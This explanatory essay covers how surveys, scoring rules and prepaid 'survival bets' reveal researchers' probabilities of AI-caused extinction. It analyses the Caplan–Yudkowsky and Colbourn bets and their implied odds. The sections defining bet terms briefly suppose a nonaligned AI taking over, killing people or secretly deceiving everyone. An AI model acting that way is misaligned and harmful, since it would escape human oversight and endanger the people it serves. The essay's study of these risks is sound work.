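# Betting on Human Survival: Can Wagers Reveal Researchers' Probabilities of AI Catastrophe?

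## Why is it hard to reward a forecast of human extinction?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers think advanced AI could cause one, and some estimate the probability, called "p(doom)" in the field. Their estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, the founder of the company AMI Labs, at less than 0.01%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

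When two people disagree this much about a probability, someone usually suggests a bet. But if they bet on human extinction and it happens, nobody will be alive to collect. The standard methods for eliciting honest probabilities have the same problem, because they also pay people after the outcome is known.

### How far apart the estimates are

The main figures for AI researchers at large come from a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. To see how much wording matters, they gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, they assigned the questions at random, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

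The main version asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no date. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave much higher probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

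People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. High estimates are unsurprising from people who had already chosen to spend their careers on such risks.

The newest figures come from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the May and June 2026 wave, in which experts considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe would be the worst event in recorded history but far short of extinction. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030. "Slow" progress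 meant AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" progress meant AI that can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | no date | 10% |
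| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP's AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The five figures in the last column don't measure the same thing, because the outcomes, dates and people differ. The choice of people alone can change the answer a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the main 2023 question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band.

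Surveys of attitudes do not settle the matter either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. One of the survey team drew the opposite conclusion from it, answering the question in the title of Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

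### Why people ask for bets

Survey respondents stake nothing on the numbers they give. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest reports on matters that nobody can check, and compares them with simply asking. Respondents with no reason to lie may still answer badly when simply asked, because working out what they believe takes effort and an unpaid respondent gains nothing by it.

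Unpaid answers about extinction seem to suffer from this. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked members of the public how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* reports that the median answer was 5% when people had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give a "1 in X" chance and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Changing the question's format changed the median by a factor of 750,000. AI researchers may be more consistent with small probabilities than the public, but Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess.

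A stated probability can also simply repeat other people's estimates. Kauk put the main 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment. A person who has read the same surveys can repeat their results just as easily.

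Another difficulty is that nobody will hold forecasters to account for their predictions of extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity made extreme forecasts for the distant future but unremarkable ones for the near future, where events would soon have shown them right or wrong. This could be because people speak more freely when nobody will check, or because these participants sincerely believe the danger will come late.

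A bet could help with all this, because a careless answer costs money and the parties have to define what they are betting on. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. A written wager would also state the date, which can change when a forecast is repeated. Hubinger's post spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticizes the figure as unsupported by data and restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

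### Betting odds, scoring rules and calibration

The idea of measuring belief through bets goes back to a 1926 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Anna would buy the ticket at any price below 30p and sell it at any price above, so her degree of belief in rain is 30%.

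Her prices have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she also values at 80p a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. Someone can sell her both tickets for £1.10, and since exactly one will pay out, she is certain to lose 10p. A person can avoid sure losses like this only if her prices obey the laws of probability. Survey respondents lose no money by giving inconsistent answers. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% through a failure to control AI, but 5% through AI advances of any kind. The narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent, but they were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups' answers should have agreed better.

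Ramsey saw that bets measure belief only roughly, because a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and some people enjoy betting while others hate it. Also, a single accepted bet shows only whether the bettor's probability is above or below the one implied by the odds.

A scoring rule avoids that last problem by asking for the probability itself and attaching a payment to it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known version in 1950, for weather forecasts. The forecaster reports a probability r. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the forecaster's payment falls by a penalty of (x − r)². Someone who believes that the probability is p therefore expects a penalty of

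p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is smallest, at zero, when r = p, so forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.17 for reporting 10%.

Economists call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some plausible formulas lack it. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, a person who believes 20% would expect to lose 0.2 + 0.6r by reporting r, and would do best to answer zero. Many rules are proper, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) compares them by how strongly they encourage a forecaster to make the forecast more precise. All of them require the forecaster to be risk-neutral, a condition Lehmann puts in a footnote. A risk-neutral forecaster cares only about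 the average payment, not how much it varies.

A forecaster can report a probability honestly and still be wrong about it. The usual test of forecast quality is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration also has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 20% is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

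Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be alive afterward to score the forecasts. People can therefore score forecasts only for periods that humanity survived, so a forecaster who always says 0% will have a perfect record as long as anyone is alive to check it.

### What extinction does to the reward

Lehmann sorts questions that are hard to check into four classes, one of which covers cases where the outcome itself would make the reward worthless. For example, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt in the next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm couldn't pay, so the employee cares about being accurate only if the firm survives, and in that case the most accurate answer is zero. Lehmann adds that experts estimating the chance that a pandemic will cause a major catastrophe would have little interest in a prize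 awarded afterwards.

Brier's rule shows how large the distortion is. Suppose that a reward is worth only w times as much to the forecaster if the catastrophe occurs as it is worth otherwise. For an ordinary event w is 1. For extinction it is 0. The expected penalty is now

wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

It is smallest where wp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which gives the best report:

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

| True belief p | Report at w = 0.5 | Report at w = 0.1 | Report at w = 0.01 | Report at w = 0 |
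|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 0% |

Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe has a 90% probability, and that money after a catastrophe would be worth a hundredth of what it is worth now. The payment rule then rewards them most, in expectation, for reporting a probability of about 8%, so even a forecaster who is not dishonest by temperament has a reason to underreport the risk.

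The odds that a forecaster reports, r/(1 − r), are w times the odds that he or she believes, so anyone who knew w could divide by it and recover the belief. But other people don't know the forecaster's w. A report of 2.4% may come from someone who believes 20% and has a w of 0.1, or from someone who believes 2.4% and values money equally whether or not extinction occurs. If w is 0, the belief can't be recovered at all, because Yampolskiy and LeCun would both do best to report zero, however different their beliefs.

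Extinction breaks the scoring rule because it removes one of the two terms of the expected penalty and leaves the other. A bigger prize doesn't fix this, because it multiplies both terms by the same number and so doesn't change which forecast is best to report. A small chance of payment is harmless on its own for the same reason. Lehmann points out that someone who wants honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate needs to repeat only one of them, as long as each forecaster has some chance of being scored.

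Bets have the same problem. Suppose Anna agrees to buy a ticket worth £1 if a catastrophe happens, at a price q payable on settlement. She gains 1 − q if the catastrophe happens and loses q if it does not. She breaks even when wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which gives the same expression for q as before. If the catastrophe is extinction, she should pay nothing for the ticket however certain she is that it will happen, and someone who shares her fears can sell any number of these tickets without risk.

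For catastrophes that leave people alive, w is unknown. Nearly nine tenths of humanity might survive the disaster in LEAP's question, and courts might still enforce their debts. Money might be worth more to the survivors than before, in which case w exceeds 1 and the best report overstates the risk. This is another reason to say whether a bet or question concerns extinction or something wider.

A reward for forecasting extinction has to reach the forecaster while they can still use it. One way to do this is a survival bet, in which an optimist who thinks catastrophe unlikely by a certain date pays a pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humans are still alive on that date. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime. Another is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for how well they predict the forecasts of a second skilled group. They can be paid as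 soon as that group has answered, but the method rewards agreement with the group, which may be wrong.

The remaining method is a proxy bet, a bet on an earlier, observable event that is thought to bear on the probability of catastrophe. LEAP's panel has forecast a suitable event, an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Winners could collect as usual, but it is hard to infer the probability of extinction from the probability of the proxy. The median AI expert on the panel gave the event 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 70%. Yet when Karger and colleagues' tournament asked in 2022 about extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%, as Grace and colleagues report.

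## How do bets on human survival work, and who has made them?

Bets are usually paid after the outcome is known, but in a survival bet the optimist pays the pessimist up front. The pessimist repays a larger sum only if humans are still alive on the agreed date.

The best-known bet is between Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was among the first to warn that AI could kill everyone. In January 2017, Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had just sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before January 1, 2030. "Nonaligned" here roughly means that the AI is outside human control and doesn't share human values.

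### What each side gains

| | January 2017 | From January 1, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The world survives | Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 | Yudkowsky pays Caplan $200 in 2017 money |
| AI ends the world before 2030 | Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 | Nobody pays |

Yudkowsky gets the $100 whether he is right or wrong, and if he is right he never has to pay the $200. Caplan gains $100 on balance if he is right. If he is wrong, he loses $100, but he would be dead and have no use for the money.

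The pessimist gets the money before the outcome, while it still has its full value, and owes the repayment only if people can still use money.

The pessimist has to spend the money before the catastrophe. If Yudkowsky left the $100 in a bank account until AI killed him, the bet would have done him no good. He can't know how long he has. A catastrophe in 2018 would have left him a year to spend the money, and one in late 2029 would leave him almost thirteen. He could spend it on enjoying himself or on trying to prevent the catastrophe. Most of the money in later survival bets has gone to prevention.

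The parties must agree on a date, what counts as survival, and the repayment multiple, R, which is the inflation-adjusted repayment divided by the sum first paid. In Caplan's bet, R is 2. A higher R is worse for the pessimist, so a pessimist who accepts a high R should think it fairly likely that they will never have to repay, although the probability we can infer from this also depends on interest rates.

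Interest rates matter because a survival bet closely resembles a loan. One person hands over money, and the other returns more of it later. This has been a problem for survival bets from the start, because a pessimist can get much the same deal by borrowing from a bank, without having to find an optimist. The bank can't collect after extinction either.

### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky proposed an "apocalypse bet" in 2007, after seeing another online poll about the date of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He thought such polls were worthless. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, might be slightly better, but it is hard to sell a contract that pays only if the market no longer exists.

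His solution was a stream of payments that changes direction. Suppose one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020, and another thinks 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. After that, the first pays the second two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the first person is ten ounces ahead. If it happens in 2025, the two are even, and if it happens in 2030, the first person is ten ounces behind.

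Yudkowsky imagined a market in these contracts, whose terms would show when traders expected the end. The market would not have measured the probability of catastrophe, because he meant "the end" to include good outcomes. A friendly superintelligence might also make gold worthless, and the contract did not distinguish this from a catastrophe.

Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason University, objected that such bets would only reproduce interest rates. Anyone who trades money now for money later is agreeing to an interest rate. That rate reflects how much people prefer to have money sooner and how likely they think it is that anyone will have to repay the money. It is very hard to separate these two factors. Yudkowsky answered that it would still be interesting to see what rate emerged among people thinking about the singularity. Hanson replied that nobody could make traders think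 about a particular topic. They would think about whatever they believed mattered most to the price.

Garett Jones (2012), also an economist at George Mason University, proposed a simpler version with one payment each way, and called it an "uninsurance policy". Ordinary insurance pays out if things go wrong, but someone who predicts doom and writes an uninsurance policy receives the premium at the start and pays out only if things go well. Jones pointed out that insurers already cover some happy events, such as a golfer's hole in one.

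Jones also suggested that, for each dollar received now, the pessimist might repay $2 after twelve years if he could put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if he could not. Caplan and Yudkowsky later agreed on nearly the same rate as Jones's secured bet, $2 for each dollar after thirteen years, but their published terms include no collateral.

Jones's readers soon noticed the resemblance to Yudkowsky's proposal. One suspected that the idea was economists' folklore, since it is the obvious way to make money from the apocalypse. *Betting on bad futures* (2012) summarized Jones's proposal on the forum LessWrong. The poster had tried to make such a bet with colleagues who were worried that the world would end later that year, apparently because of a film, but all of them had so far refused.

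In the discussion under that summary, someone remarked that you bet on the world ending soon by taking out loans and against it by issuing them. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had answered Hanson's objection. Rereading the old exchange, he found the objection "a bit knockdown" and thought he should have admitted this at the time.

He nevertheless took Caplan's $100 five years later. Caplan didn't claim to have avoided the objection either. He described the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could turn $100 into $200 by 2030 without betting.

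### The bets on record

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first large bet modeled on Caplan's, made seven years later. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to prefer animal welfare charities and wanted more money for them. He approached Greg Colbourn, an investor who believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

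Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He must pay during January 2028, either to Grilo or to an organization Grilo chooses. Colbourn would have preferred a deadline five years away, but said he had made an exception so that the first bet of this kind would happen. Grilo published the terms on June 4, 2024.

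Colbourn's next agreement was a promise of a gift. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), a forum user called bruce reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn had chosen. Colbourn separately promised bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, as long as more than a billion biological humans are alive each time. bruce shared a template for the deed, a formal signed document, hoping others would find it easier to enforce than a wager. Colbourn's promised total of $7,500 gives an R of 1.5, the lowest of any arrangement on record. One reader offered to do the same with half the money and a threshold of five billion people, but thought "donation trade" was a better name than "wager".

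*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), posted on Caplan's blog *Bet On It* on April 21, reports that he found a second opponent, Colbourn, who accepted the 2017 terms with larger sums: $250 from Caplan against $500 from Colbourn. Caplan had already paid. The deadline is again the start of 2030, so he stands to double his money in less than four years instead of thirteen. He called this a much better deal for himself than the first bet, but added that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

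| Agreed | Optimist | Pessimist | Paid first | Repayment, before inflation | Deadline | Who must be alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Caplan | Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | Biological humans on the Earth's surface |
| By June 4, 2024 | Grilo | Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | Colbourn or any of his heirs |
| By March 13, 2025 | bruce | Colbourn | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026, then January 2028 | Over a billion biological humans |
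| By April 21, 2026 | Caplan | Colbourn | $250 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | As in 2017 |

The July 2026 installment of the gift was the first repayment due under any of these agreements. The world's population was above eight billion, so Colbourn owed the money, but it is unclear whether he has paid it.

A fifth bet may belong on the list. In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong mentioned having bet $1,000 about two years earlier with Tobias Baumann, who studies how the future could contain vast suffering. The bet resolves in 2030. The commenter was probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He didn't say what the bet was about or who paid first, so it may not concern survival.

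Kokotajlo has made another prepaid bet whose terms are public. He received $1,000 and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. As in a survival bet, he was paid first, but he keeps the money if AGI arrives, even if it turns out well for everyone.

The same commenter had earlier written *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, a post about betting on the early arrival of powerful AI, which extends prepayment to things other than money. In one proposal, someone who expects powerful AI to come late spends a share of their working hours for five years on projects the author chooses. The author then spends the same share of his hours on the other person's projects for the rest of his life. He suspected this was too much to ask of anyone. He also offered to trade influence after the singularity for influence now, because he cared little how much he would have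 afterward.

In other recent AI bets, the loser pays after the outcome is known, as is usual, because both parties expect to be around to settle. In 2025, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, defined by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia (*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). Grilo has bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. There may also be survival bets that nobody has written about.

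### What counts as the end of the world

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the 2017 bet, which are by far the most detailed. For him to win, there must be no "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", and an AGI outside human control must be diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little value. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy across the universe that our descendants could one day use. Yudkowsky noted that its loss is what he really cares about, but he conceded that Caplan wins outright if ordinary people are still walking around. Caplan later said he would have agreed to bet on complete human extinction. Yudkowsky insisted on specifying the surface of the Earth because some people might survive in mine shafts.

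The winner also depends on the cause. Caplan wins if someone deliberately uses an obedient AGI to end the world, but Yudkowsky wins if someone builds an AGI and simply turns it loose, because that counts as nonaligned AI. Yudkowsky has to pay if the world looks as it does now and nothing resembling AGI is definitely known to have happened, even if an AI has taken over and is deceiving everyone, or we live in a simulation.

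Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended. He is right that the cause makes no difference if everyone dies. But it does matter if a few people survive in shelters, because they could collect after a nuclear war but not after an AI takeover.

Neither of the other two agreements mentions a cause. Despite the title of Grilo's post, a pandemic that killed everyone would release Colbourn from his debt just as an AI that did so would. The table shows how the wording of each agreement would apply to some possible disasters.

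| What has happened by the deadline | Must the pessimist repay under Caplan's terms? | Under Grilo's? | Under the gift deed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonaligned AI kills everyone | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes, but nobody can collect | No | No |
| Nonaligned AI takes over and only people in mines survive | No | Yes, if Colbourn or an heir is among them | No |
| Nuclear war leaves only people in mines | Yes | Yes, if Colbourn or an heir is among them | No |
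| Nonaligned AI takes over and leaves 500 million people on the surface | Yes | Yes, if Colbourn or an heir is among them | No |
| Nonaligned AI takes over and kills nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows how much narrower these bets are than the main 2023 survey question, which also counted permanent disempowerment. Someone who thinks AI will probably take control forever but leave people alive could answer 90% to that question and still expect to lose every bet on the list. The gift deed has the broadest definition of catastrophe among the bets, but Colbourn could still keep the money only if about seven in every eight people died.

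The wording also produces some odd results. If everyone willingly uploaded their minds to computers, Caplan would win, because no nonaligned AI would have ended the world. Under the gift deed, Colbourn would owe nothing, because the deed counts only biological humans and none would be left. Under Grilo's terms, the condition for repayment would not be met if Colbourn and all his heirs died in an accident, even if the rest of humanity survived.

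All four agreements adjust the repayment for inflation. Without this, a pessimist could gain a lot from rising prices alone. At 3% inflation, $200 in 2030 would buy what about $136 bought in 2017. Caplan and Yudkowsky chose the US consumer price index, and agreed to find another index or ask a third party if the official one disappeared or became "totally bogus under the Trump administration". Grilo and Colbourn adjust the €20,000 for the change in US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027, so a 10% rise would make the debt €22,000. They use an American index for a debt in euros, which exposes both to differences between American and European inflation. As bruce suggests, the parties could also fix the repayment as a number of shares in an index fund, so the optimist would not miss out on a rising stock market.

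Long bets also need a rule in case one of the parties dies. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that a 50-year-old who bets on 2080 would have to bind his estate. Under the 2017 terms, Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only if he or she has inherited more than $200 from him. If Grilo dies or can't decide, Colbourn must send the money to the last organization Grilo named. When they made the bet, that was The Humane League, an animal charity.

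### How few people have bet

Five people appear in the table of bets, and Yudkowsky is the only one known to be an AI researcher. Caplan is an economist. Colbourn invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency and supports PauseAI, Grilo is a donor who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, and bruce does not mention a profession. If the Baumann bet is about survival, it would add one or two researchers. By comparison, thousands of AI researchers answered the 2023 survey.

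At the exchange rate Grilo used, the four optimists paid about $16,250 in total, all but $100 of it in bets with Colbourn. That $100 went to Yudkowsky, and $15,900 of the rest went to the two PauseAI organizations. The only survival bet that certainly involves an AI researcher could cost him $200 in 2017 money.

Pessimists willing to bet have been much harder to find than optimists. Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", as Caplan put it, but for nine years none of them tried to make the same bet. Colbourn had been offering a similar bet on X for about a year before Grilo accepted, and has said he would bet up to $250,000. In replies to Grilo's announcement, at least half a dozen people offered to bet on survival, for sums from $100 to six figures, and nobody clearly volunteered to join Colbourn. One person who wanted to bet against him was also worried about AI, but didn't expect it to kill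 everyone by the end of 2027.

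## What probability do the terms of a survival bet imply?

In an ordinary bet, the stakes alone give the implied probability. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 of a $300,000 pot, so it breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%.

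The probability implied by a survival bet depends on how strongly the pessimist prefers money now to money later. With a repayment multiple of 2, the pessimist gets $100 now and pays back $200 years later only if humanity survives. These terms would imply a probability of 50% if the pessimist valued $100 in 2030 as much as $100 now, but most people would rather have the money now.

### The break-even formula

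Let p be a bettor's probability that a catastrophe cancels the debt before the deadline, T the number of years between the two payments, and R the repayment multiple. Let r be the yearly rate, after inflation, at which the bettor would trade money now for money at the deadline if they were sure to be alive then. Someone whose r is 5% is equally happy with $100 today or $105 in a year.

The pessimist receives $1, which they value as much as (1 + r)^T dollars at the deadline. In exchange, they owe R dollars with probability 1 − p. They gain on average if

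(1 + r)^T > (1 − p)R,

which means that p must be greater than

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

The break-even probability is p*. The optimist takes the other side of the exchange, so they gain if their own probability of catastrophe, p, is below p*. The formula assumes that neither side minds risk and that the pessimist always pays what they owe.

In Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, T is 13 and R is 2. If r is 2%, then (1 + r)^T is 1.29, and p* is 1 − 1.29/2, or 35%. The table gives p* for all four agreements at several values of r.

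| Agreement | Years | R | p* if r = 0% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 | 2 | 50% | 35% | 6% | below zero | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 | 2 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| bruce–Colbourn gift deed | 1.33 and 2.83 | 1.5 | 33% | 30% | 26% | 18% | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | 3.7 | 2 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% | 21% |

The implied interest rate is the annual real rate at which the initial payment would grow into the repayment. With a single repayment, it equals R^(1/T) − 1. If a pessimist's r is higher than this rate, p* is negative, and they gain from the bet even if they are certain humanity will survive.

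The first row shows why Caplan (2017) called his wager primarily a bet on interest rates. An r of 2% gives a break-even probability of 35%, an r of 5% gives 6%, and an r of 5.5% gives about zero. Grilo's bet has a much shorter term, so moving r from 2% to 5% changes its break-even probability by only six percentage points.

A higher repayment multiple also makes r matter less. If Yudkowsky had promised $1,000 for Caplan's $100, p* would have been 90% with r at 0% and 81% with r at 5%. But only someone nearly certain of doom would gain from those terms.

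Yudkowsky may once have accepted an even higher multiple. A reader commenting on Caplan's announcement said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. If r is zero, Yudkowsky expects to gain as long as he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. He might think so because such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but a person who thought nobody would ever build one could accept the same terms. The bet also has no deadline, so it isn't a survival bet and we have no T to put into the formula.

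The gift deed has two due dates, so the formula needs a small change. The table uses one probability for both dates, as if a catastrophe would cancel both payments or neither. At an r of 5%, the break-even probability is then 26%. If the risk is instead the same in every month, the break-even probability is about 17% by July 2026 and 33% by January 2028.

bruce described the deed's implied odds as less favorable than those of Grilo's bet. R is indeed lower, but bruce is also due to get the money back sooner, and the implied interest rates are almost identical. At an r of 5%, all three of Colbourn's agreements break even at a risk of about 13% a year.

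### What an accepted bet shows

A survival bet shows only that the pessimist's probability is probably above p* and the optimist's is probably below it. If both have an r of 5%, the terms Colbourn accepted from Grilo are consistent with any probability from 40% to 100% for Colbourn and any from 0% to 40% for Grilo.

Grilo thought that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year, or about one in 2.7 million by the deadline. The terms don't show this, because someone who put the risk at 35% would also have gained by taking his side.

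Hard bargaining wouldn't have revealed Grilo's probability of extinction either. Suppose Colbourn had pushed him down to the smallest repayment he would accept for his €10,000. With an r of 5%, Grilo would have needed about €11,961 if he thought extinction was impossible, and less than half a cent more if he put the risk at one in ten million, as he actually did. With an r of 5.1%, he would have needed another €42. The repayment therefore couldn't show whether he put the risk at one in ten million or zero unless his r was known very precisely.

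Bargaining works better for large probabilities. A pessimist with an r of 5% who would agree to repay double under Grilo's terms, but not triple, must have a probability between 40% and 60%. Nobody seems to have published a series of offers like this.

Each limit also covers only catastrophes before the bet's deadline. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone in the 2030s should refuse to bet that it will happen by 2027. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of a person who bets on collapse by 2030, loses, and then dies in a catastrophe in 2032.

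The two parties may also have different values of r, and then they can both gain from a bet without disagreeing about AI. Suppose Caplan's opponent has an r of 6% and Caplan has an r of 2%. The opponent gains at any probability of catastrophe, and Caplan gains if he thinks the probability is below 35%. If both put it at 10%, they would both gain, and the bet would simply be a loan from a patient person to an impatient one.

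This may apply to Colbourn. He thought there was about a 50% chance that extinction would release him from the debt to Grilo, above the 40% threshold. But he also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived. Someone who can invest at that return has an r above 21%, and should take Grilo's money even if they don't fear AI.

Different values of r can also prevent a bet between people who do disagree. Someone once suggested that Grilo pay him $50,000 and get back $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. He had calculated the repayment by adding a fifth for the odds and then 4.5% a year for interest. Before rounding, the odds imply a probability of 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, that AI could do the job by then. Grilo replied that $50,000 was too much of his savings. He also thought shares might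 return about 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000, more than he would get from the bet even if he was certain to win.

We can draw these conclusions only if people bet for the money. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the idea for the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he suggested, partly as a joke, that Caplan bet on the survival of the world. We shouldn't infer a probability of at least 35% from that bet.

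### Why not just borrow the money?

The economist Scott Sumner doubted that the 2017 bet was more than a loan. He asked Caplan whether his own mortgage would still be due if the world ended. This is Robin Hanson's objection about interest rates, applied to a single bettor.

*Loans are bets on doom* compares the payments in a survival bet to those in a loan. An optimist who pays $100 today and gets $200 back in ten years has made a loan at 7.18% a year, with the principal and all the interest due at the end. Banks call this a balloon payment loan.

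Suppose a pessimist can borrow in this way at a real interest rate of b. For each dollar, they will owe (1 + b)^T if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. Under a survival bet, they will owe R on the same condition. The loan is better whenever (1 + b)^T is less than R, which means whenever b is below the implied interest rate. The probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces the expected cost of both debts by the same proportion. A pessimist should prefer a loan at 8% to a bet with an implied rate of 21% whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 99%.

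The same reasoning applies to an optimist who would otherwise invest the money. Caplan's savings would be as useless to him after extinction as Yudkowsky's promise. If he expects to earn less than 5.5% a year elsewhere, he should make the bet even if he thinks the world will probably end.

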